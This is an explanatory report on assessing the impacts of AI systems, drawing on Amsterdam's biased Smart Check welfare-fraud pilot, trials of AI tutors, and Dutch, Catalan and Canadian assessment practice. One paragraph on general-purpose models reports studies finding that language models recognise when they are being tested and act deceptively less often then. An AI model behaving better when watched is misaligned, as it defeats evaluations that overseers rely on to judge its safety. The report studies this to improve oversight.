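The city went ahead with a test of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, in which staff re-examined the flagged applications without any consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city compared the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch nationals, according to Lighthouse Reports. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. But Dutch nationals did worse on another measure, the share of flags that were wrong, which was 39.6% for them and 33.3% for other applicants.

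The city also measured bias in the decisions of its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. It then tried to correct the model by changing the weight of cases in the training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applications that did not deserve investigation. The difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and accuracy improved by 20% in internal tests.

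| More often wrongly flagged | Caseworkers | First model | Corrected model, before the pilot | Corrected model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| By gender | Women | Men | Men | Women |

In spring and summer 2023 (accounts differ on the exact months), the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, and this time the flags had real consequences. The model flagged more people than the city had planned and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against parents, which the city had not looked for and the correction had made worse in earlier tests.

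The training data partly explain this. More than half of the past cases in the data were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will probably flag too many people, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but it may partly be chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a difference of about 22%. Even if the model treated both groups alike, a difference at least this large would arise about one time in six.

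The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain as well. The Pulitzer Center's account says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. But the team could not rule out that the model discriminated, and in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about 500,000 euros on the project, plus 35,000 euros for Deloitte.

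The pilot served its purpose by exposing the problems after 1,600 applications rather than after many years. But Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks it should never have begun, because a government should not judge citizens by data on other people's past behaviour. That objection applies whatever the pilot's results. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping was also a choice with consequences. The city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

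### AI tutors in different classrooms

A system that works in one place may fail in another, even if the technology is sound. Studies of AI tutors published in 2026 show how much results can differ. They report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which the company's tutor improved pupils' mathematics. Researchers randomly assigned half of 48 classrooms to use the tutor in two of their four weekly lessons. The teachers, who had a day of training, introduced each topic, had pupils work with the tutor in pairs and then led a discussion. Stronger pupils benefited most. The trial estimated that a pupil of average ability gained 0.26 standard deviations, but one who started a standard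 deviation below average gained only about 0.06. An assessor concerned with equality as well as education would therefore record a widening gap alongside the benefit.

An AI tutor in Tennessee produced much smaller gains. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. Randomly chosen grades used the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial sessions. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, similar to the gain expected from the same website without AI, based on other research. This is probably because pupils seldom used the tutor. Almost all tried it, but the typical pupil asked it for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

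In an experiment at the University of Maryland, described in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave some instructors an AI tutor for their course websites. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Students with access also took less part in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

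Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the tutor caused the drop in grades. According to the trial's paper, which he quotes, only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor. If the whole effect came from those students, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the bottom 1%. Access might have affected the others indirectly, for instance if instructors taught differently because they expected the tutor to help. But with only 30 instructors in the trial, differences in how they teach and grade could also have influenced the result.

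A larger trial found the opposite. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) let instructors design their own AI tools and measured learning with exams that students took without AI.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland | 19 universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 | Pupils in remedial maths at 18 schools | 2,379 | 7,200 |
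| How they got the tutor | As part of lessons the teacher planned | One click away during practice | On the course website | Through tools the instructor designed |
| Actual use | 69% reached the planned 12 hours | On a third of practice days for the typical pupil | About 15% tried it | Uneven, according to instructors |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to 0.08 a year | −0.37 | +0.32 |

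Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to fit the tools to their own classes. That is plausible, but instructors in Maryland also had some control. They chose the course materials for the tutor and could make it guide students instead of giving answers, though only two had this setting turned on at the end of term. The trials also differ in age group, subject and country, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

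Anyone who had used one of these trials to predict another's result could have been badly wrong. Oreopoulos and Low recommend basing projections on how students actually use a tutor rather than on what it can do in principle. Likewise, if another city reports good results from the same benefits model, officials in the invented city need to know whether the other city's caseworkers phone applicants before withholding a payment.

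### Why general-purpose models are harder to assess

Unlike Smart Check, which had one task, a general-purpose model such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini can do many, and its provider cannot know everyone it will affect. In the trial by Li and colleagues, 25 instructors built 33 types of tool, including role-play with simulated organisations, practice for exams and help with finding course materials. An assessor would need to consider different values for each type. For example, role-play might spread stereotypes, while a tool that answers routine questions might mean students seldom talk to their instructor.

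Good behaviour in one setting can also be harmful in another. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler imagine a household robot with a rule to tell the truth. When the police of an oppressive state come to the door, the robot reveals where a dissident is hiding.

The model may also change during the assessment. Google updated Gemini after six weeks of the Sierra Leone trial, so pupils used version 2.5 Pro at first and version 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks, and the result reflects a mixture of the two. Google did this deliberately, because schools would also get updates, but it means that the results of a careful trial may apply to a product that no longer exists when they come out.

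Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which matters if it changes their behaviour. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each at random, the best model rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models acted deceptively less often when they knew they were being tested. Test results can therefore make a model look better behaved than it would be in use, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test.

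The most practical response is to assess each use rather than the model itself, using material from real work. If the city wanted a language model to write letters about checks, it could test the model on old cases with names removed and ask former applicants to read the letters. The city would need a new assessment if caseworkers began using the same model to summarise applicants' files.

### Scenarios, pilots and gradual release

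Writing scenarios is the easiest way to predict a system's effects, because people can do it before anything is built. In *Anticipating impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) asked 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators to write stories about how generative AI might affect the news, and compared what each group expected. Affected people may think of consequences that developers would not. In the city, a cleaner who receives benefits might write about turning down extra shifts because a change in her income could trigger a check. The city could then look for that effect by comparing how often people report extra hours before and after the launch.

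A scenario cannot show how likely its events are. A vivid scenario may also get more attention than a common but dull problem. The Participation Council in Amsterdam feared discrimination, and its concern proved justified, but nobody seems to have predicted that a correction meant to protect migrants would be followed by a bias against Dutch nationals. Scenarios are therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than whether to launch.

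The city has to run the model to learn how often something happens. It can start with a silent test, in which the model scores real applications but nobody acts on the scores. This harms no applicants and uses realistic data, but it can't show how staff and applicants will adapt. A live pilot can show that, at some risk to the people in it. The most informative pilot would randomly assign new applications to either the model or the existing checks, which would preserve a baseline for comparison that Amsterdam may have lost.

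Pilots often miss rare harms. If the city's pilot covered a tenth of a year's applications, about 140 correct payments would be late. At the rate assumed earlier, one lost home per 1,000 late payments, the pilot would have a 13% chance of including even one lost home. The city would have to rely on warning signs, such as letters from landlords.

Applicants also can't easily refuse to take part, since they need the money. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. His conditions for such an experiment include containing the risks, increasing the scale gradually, being able to stop, and giving the people concerned some influence over it. Amsterdam's city council learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin. The invented city could ask its council to vote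 first, and promise emergency payments to anyone in the pilot whose correct benefit is late. It should also decide in advance what result would end the pilot, because otherwise the project's staff could always ask for another year.

Gradual release extends the same idea to the full launch. The University of Maryland's provost asked for the trial of the AI tutor before offering it to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps in 2019, from the smallest version to the largest, and looked for signs of misuse along the way. This took nine months, long enough to notice a wave of spam but not a slow change in how people read or write. Gradual release also works only if the developer can still decide against the next step, and a developer cannot take back copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

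After launch, the city needs to keep looking for effects it didn't expect. In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe calls for repeated reviews that consider changes in both the system and the world around it. The model's records don't include the errors it misses, so caseworkers should also check a random sample of unflagged applications. If 600 of the 38,000 contain an error, a sample of 1,000 should include about 16. If caseworkers found 40, the model would be missing far more errors than the city had assumed.

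Monitoring is of little use if the city can no longer act on the results. Collingridge thought that people who cannot foresee the effects of a technology should prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For the city, this means a contract it can leave without a large penalty and enough caseworkers who still know how to check applications by hand. Amsterdam could stop its pilot at once partly because its old procedure was still in place.

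### How accurate past predictions have been

Few published studies compare the harms an AI impact assessment predicted with those that later occurred. No study seems to have done this systematically across many systems, so nobody can say how often such assessments are right. The cases in this section offer a few direct comparisons.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Smart Check would treat most groups more equally than caseworkers did | It was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers had been |
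| Smart Check would select applications better than staff | It was no better |
| Fewer people would face needless checks | The model flagged more people |
| Pupils in Sierra Leone would use the tutor only modestly | 69% reached the planned 12 hours |

The first three predictions come from the city's entry in the Algorithm Register. The entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended, and still lists them as advantages. Google's team had low expectations in Sierra Leone because only around 5% of people typically take up a new educational tool voluntarily. Journalists and researchers chose these few cases because they were interesting, so they don't show that most predictions fail.

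Environmental impact assessment has a longer record than AI impact assessment. In 1991 the ecologist Ralf Buckley compared predictions from Australian environmental assessments with later monitoring results, using only predictions that were precise enough to test. Their average accuracy was 44%, where 100% would be an exact match. Accuracy was 53% when the impact was as bad as predicted or milder, but 33% when it was worse. Effects on dust levels or water are easier to measure than effects on dignity, so there is little reason to expect predictions about AI to be more accurate.

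It would be hard to compare predictions about AI systems fairly with their actual effects, even with good records. If a city predicts that a system will cause families to fall behind on their rent, introduces emergency payments and then sees no arrears, the prediction may look wrong even though it led the city to prevent the harm. If an organisation abandons a system after an assessment, nobody can find out whether the warnings were justified. Vague predictions can't be proved wrong, because "some applicants may experience delays" would fit 14 late payments or 14,000.

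The city could at least make its forecast possible to check. Before launch, it might publish a forecast of no more than 1,400 late payments in the first year, affecting at most 5% of correct applications in either group. It might also name someone outside the benefits office to report the actual figures. That person should also interview applicants, because comparing the figures will not reveal harms that nobody predicted.

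## What assessments change in practice

Once the city has listed the values at stake, rated the harms and weighed them against 900,000 euros of errors found, it has to decide what to do with the model. It can drop the plan, redesign it, add safeguards, or go ahead and review the results later. The literature on assessment methods describes these choices in detail, but there is much less evidence on how often an assessment has led to one choice over another.

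### From a result to a decision

Rintamäki and Pandit define four outcomes for a rights assessment under the AI Act, which organisations could record in machine-readable form.

| Outcome | Consequence | How it might arise in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | The organisation should not use the system | The model finds errors only if it uses data on ethnic origin |
| High residual risk | The organisation should not continue with the system as planned | Families would still miss their rent despite every safeguard, so the city redesigns the process to pay first and check afterwards |
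| Acceptable risk | The organisation may continue, although some risk remains | The city pays half of each flagged benefit at once and reviews the delays every three months |
| Mitigated risk | The organisation may continue because it has dealt with all the risks | Unlikely, since the model will always flag some correct applications |

The hard choice is between the second and third outcomes, and neither the definitions nor Article 27 specifies how much remaining risk is acceptable. Article 27 requires a deployer to carry out the assessment and notify the authority, but it doesn't require the deployer to stop after a bad result. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, may still forbid the use.

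The Council of Europe's HUDERIA ranks avoiding a harm first, then reducing it, then restoring people to their earlier situation, and finally compensating them. The city could avoid the delays by paying on time, or reduce them by checking flagged applications within two days. If a family has already fallen behind on rent, the city could restore the family's position by paying the landlord the overdue rent.

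Compensation comes last even though it is often cheap. If each late payment cost an applicant 25 euros in bank charges, the city could refund all 1,400 for 35,000 euros, about 4% of the value of the errors found. The refund would not make up for three weeks of borrowing money for food, though a finance department might find it attractive.

### Whether to build the system at all

HUDERIA also includes six "zero questions", which help a team decide whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks. The team considers them during the first risk analysis and can return to them after planning safeguards.

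| What the team considers | What the city knows |
|---|---|
| Whether AI suits the problem, or existing methods would do better | A clearer application form might prevent many errors, and the city has not tried one |
| Whether the system will meet the organisation's needs | It should find 600 of 1,200 errors |
| Whether its effects will be fair across groups | Correct applications from group A are likely to be late about twice as often as those from group B |
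| Whether the data are good enough | The records show only the errors that somebody found |
| Whether there are enough staff and money to run it safely | Quick checks and emergency payments would both need caseworkers |
| Whether people could misuse it or extend it to other purposes | Another department might treat a flag as evidence of fraud |

The first question includes the risk that AI adds to the current situation, so the team needs a baseline to answer it. The Council of Europe sets no pass mark, so two teams with the same answers could reach different decisions. But it treats incompatibility with human rights as a separate reason not to build or use a system.

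Value-based engineering requires an organisation's leaders to be ready from the start to give up a product, even a profitable one. The timing matters because officials who have approved a purchase may find it hard to disregard the money already spent. If the city has paid its supplier 200,000 euros, that money is gone whether or not the model is launched, so it should not count in favour of launching. Readiness is also difficult to verify, because a firm can promise to stop for a good enough reason and then decide that no reason is good enough. The promise would be more convincing if the firm wrote down in advance which results would make it stop.

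### Evidence from Dutch public bodies

The most detailed evidence on completed assessments comes from the Netherlands. In 2021 Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (IAMA in Dutch) for the interior ministry. To complete it, a team of legal, technical and other staff discusses why the organisation wants an algorithm, which data and methods it involves, how people will use the output, and which fundamental rights it affects.

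*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilots of the IAMA. The discussions were planned to take five hours in total, usually over two or three days, with three to 20 people. Participants who had doubted the value of the exercise said afterwards that they were pleasantly surprised. One organisation found problems that it also needed to address outside the project. In some pilots, the team found no effect on fundamental rights but did find ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people in charge.

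Straatman and colleagues don't report how many of the 15 algorithms changed as a result, or whether any organisation stopped using one. The pilots were also a poor test of whether an assessment can stop a project, because almost all concerned an algorithm that was already developed or in use. The organisations had volunteered and chosen their own cases, so very risky or controversial algorithms were less likely to be included. Even so, the ministry had trouble finding enough participants.

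Straatman and colleagues explain that a finding of disproportionate harm in an IAMA is a reason to revise or stop an algorithm, but a favourable finding is not meant as permission to go ahead. They worry that organisations will still treat the document as a box to tick. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights give the same warning about the assessment under Article 27.

Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) examined the answers organisations give in IAMAs. The ministry invited dozens of organisations to take part, and five supplied a total of ten completed IAMAs, each with 57 questions. The researchers called an answer complete if it covered every element of the question and gave reasons, and sufficient if it covered the main elements briefly. They could not judge some answers, mostly because part of the text was unreadable.

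| Part of the IAMA | Questions | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why: aims and values | 8 | 54% | 14% | 27% |
| What: data and algorithm | 23 | 37% | 18% | 39% |
| How: use and effects | 19 | 57% | 19% | 18% |
| Fundamental rights | 7 | 46% | 11% | 35% |

About 30% of the 570 answers were incomplete. Four of the ten documents were of high quality, with reasoned answers to most questions. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often only a few keywords long. In several, the answer to a question about how open the organisation could be about its algorithm was "very open".

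The necessity test was the weakest part of the rights assessment, because teams often had not looked for alternatives or milder measures. In three of the ten documents, it wasn't clear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve. If the city wrote only that it wanted to "modernise its checks", nobody could tell whether a better application form would be enough. Interviewees told Blijden and colleagues that necessity was often discussed too late, because the algorithm already existed. Some organisations described assessing existing algorithms as "overdue maintenance".

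Blijden and colleagues judged only whether the answers fitted the questions and were consistent, so a complete answer could still be false. Organisations that trusted their own work were probably more willing to share it, which suggests that the average IAMA may be worse than the ones they studied. A poor document can still follow a good discussion. All five organisations said that the IAMA had helped them start talking about ethics, which they had hardly done before. But not every organisation had settled how the result should affect decisions, so a team could have a thoughtful discussion that the responsible manager never heard about.

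*Human rights in AI impact assessment*, by Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, draws on interviews with 15 people who developed or assessed AI in Dutch public institutions. Almost all of them knew about general principles for responsible AI, but most of the 11 projects studied had no official or clear process for assessing impact.

### Evidence from Catalonia and Canada

The four Catalan cases offer clearer evidence of redesign, such as the university's decision to show predictions about individual students only to their tutors. But the four organisations helped develop the method, and Mantelero and colleagues include people from three universities, a bank and a town council. The organisations are therefore likely to have used the method with unusual care.

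The Catalan Data Protection Authority's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) lists the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities among the model's adopters. According to Rijo, the authority has also said that Brazil uses the model as a reference. This uptake shows that regulators find the model useful, but not that applicants, patients or employees are better off.

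Canadian departments have to publish their results, so outsiders can read assessments that nobody selected for a study. But the published assessments give an incomplete picture of what the process changes, because departments publish the final version before launch. A department that abandoned a system during design might have nothing to publish. Someone who read every published assessment could then conclude that assessments never stop projects, even if they had stopped several of the worst ones.

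A score that is too low can also reduce the scrutiny a system gets, and the unemployment insurance model may have gone without an expert review for this reason.

### Which values get attention

Assessments cover privacy and data protection most thoroughly. Blijden and colleagues also received six privacy assessments, all completed reasonably well to excellently. The same algorithm could have a detailed privacy assessment and a hasty IAMA. In the Canadian unemployment insurance assessment, most of the risk points also came from the questions about data.

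In his note for the European Commission, Mantelero finds that data protection impact assessments pay only limited attention to other fundamental rights, although the law already requires a broader view. Rijo quotes him as explaining that assessors justify their decisions in data protection terms, which "largely obscures the rationale" concerning other rights. In the city, such an assessor might write at length about who can open an applicant's file and hardly mention the three-week delay.

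Data protection assessments can be narrow even within their own field. In a legal opinion on the draft AI Act, AWO (2023) said they probably stress security and confidentiality over broader risks to rights. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* draws on interviews with 26 professionals from 17 countries. One of its main findings was a perceived neglect of the interests of the people whose data organisations process. It also found that assessors rarely considered trade-offs between protection goals.

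Equal treatment comes up often, but organisations don't always understand it. Some teams answered the IAMA questions about bias by describing the quality of their data, and others listed the indicators they had used. Accurate data can still lead to unequal treatment, as the delays in group A show.

Nobody seems to have counted how often completed assessments mention each right, so we can't tell whether, say, dignity comes up more often than freedom of expression. Assessments probably focus on privacy more because organisations have expertise in it than because they believe other rights matter less. Organisations have privacy officers and guidance from data protection authorities. Most of the organisations that Blijden and colleagues studied had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist. More training and worked examples might therefore help, though organisations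 would still have an interest in a favourable result.

### Two criticisms of self-assessment

That interest is central to *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst. Regulators need the developer's cooperation because the developer has most of the information and expertise an assessment depends on. But firms also want to make a profit and avoid liability. Selbst expects them to use their discretion to turn a duty to think about harm into a duty to produce documents, as companies have done with other laws. If the city's supplier tested its model in five towns and reported only the three where it did well, the city could complete its assessment honestly and still badly underestimate the delays.

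Selbst doesn't conclude that governments should give up on assessments. He distinguishes the aim of making firms deal with harms early from the aim of creating records that regulators can learn from. Firms can easily frustrate the first, but the second can succeed even if compliance is poor. The Dutch evaluation supports him on the second aim. Six of the ten documents were weak, yet together they showed which questions people misunderstood and where they needed help. These findings can help improve the next version of the IAMA, but they do little for the people the ten algorithms affect now.

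Jacob Metcalf and colleagues raise a different problem in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They argue that an "impact" is a category people construct to represent harms, not simply a harm that assessors find, and that whoever runs the assessment has great influence over what the category includes. An organisation will tend to choose impacts it can easily measure and manage, and these may differ greatly from the harms people suffer.

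The city's benefits office could, for example, define the impact as the change in average payment time. The 4,200 weeks of delay, spread over 38,800 correct applications, come to about three quarters of a day each. An assessment that reported "an average delay of less than one day" would be accurate, but it would not show that some families had waited three weeks. Better information from the supplier would not solve this problem, because the city would already have all the relevant data and would have chosen a convenient way to summarise them.

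The IAMAs show signs of the same problem. When asked how an algorithm would affect citizens, teams often answered from the organisation's point of view. In discussions of fundamental rights, they sometimes turned quickly to how the algorithm would benefit those rights. Metcalf and colleagues recommend defining impacts with affected communities and people with different kinds of expertise, and keeping those definitions as close as possible to the harms people experience. They also stress that accountability requires someone outside the organisation who can demand changes.

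### Publication, outside review and the power to object

Publishing assessments is the simplest response to both criticisms, because it lets outsiders look for missing harms and weak reasoning. Canada has gone furthest in requiring it. Anyone can see, for example, that the department responsible for the unemployment insurance model used the same paragraph to justify its ratings for rights and for equality. But publication doesn't ensure that weak answers are corrected, and the published form gives no sign that anyone made the department revise this one.

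Dutch members of parliament have also called for publication, and the government has said that organisations can put their results in the national Algorithm Register. But Blijden and colleagues obtained their ten documents only by promising not to identify the organisations. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, deployers report to an authority rather than to the public. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires public bodies to enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, but a summary may omit the reasoning that an outsider would want to check. With full publication, staff may write less frankly about a model's weaknesses if they expect journalists to read the document. The city could publish the ratings and reasons, and share details that would help people evade its checks only with the regulator.

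Independent review can go deeper, but its results depend on what the reviewers examine. Amsterdam's advisers approved Smart Check before the live pilot revealed its bias, which suggests that reviewing plans and earlier tests cannot replace watching a system in use. In the Dutch evaluation, four of the five organisations had a guide for the process, and three of those four hired the guide from outside. The guides mostly kept the discussion on topic, but Blijden and colleagues found no consistent link between the amount of guidance and the quality of the answers. A reviewer who knows social security law and can test the model would probably help more than someone skilled at chairing discussions.

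Regulators could obtain information that organisations don't publish. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from a Spanish consumer organisation, distinguishes market surveillance authorities from the national authorities that protect fundamental rights. Article 77 of the AI Act lets the fundamental rights authorities request documentation that the Act requires when they need it for their work. This addresses Selbst's concern about information more directly than publication does, though an authority still can't obtain records of a test that the supplier never recorded. Since Article 27 won't apply until December 2027, nobody yet knows how often authorities will ask for more than the completed form.

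Affected people have rarely had the power to block a system. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council three times, but the council's advice was not binding and the city went ahead against it. Environmental assessment has a longer tradition of public participation, but Skoric and colleagues note that critics still complain of poor consultation, weak reports and too little monitoring.

Courts have sometimes forced changes that assessments could not. CECU's examples of algorithmic harm include SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil-society groups and a trade union challenged it, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. The government then stopped using SyRI. Consultation had not achieved this, but the ruling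 came more than five years after the legislation took effect, and few benefit applicants could bring such a case themselves.

The invented city could give applicants some of this power much earlier. It might let a panel of applicants delay the launch until the city council had debated the panel's objections and voted in public. The council could still overrule the panel, but it would have to explain why before any payments were late.
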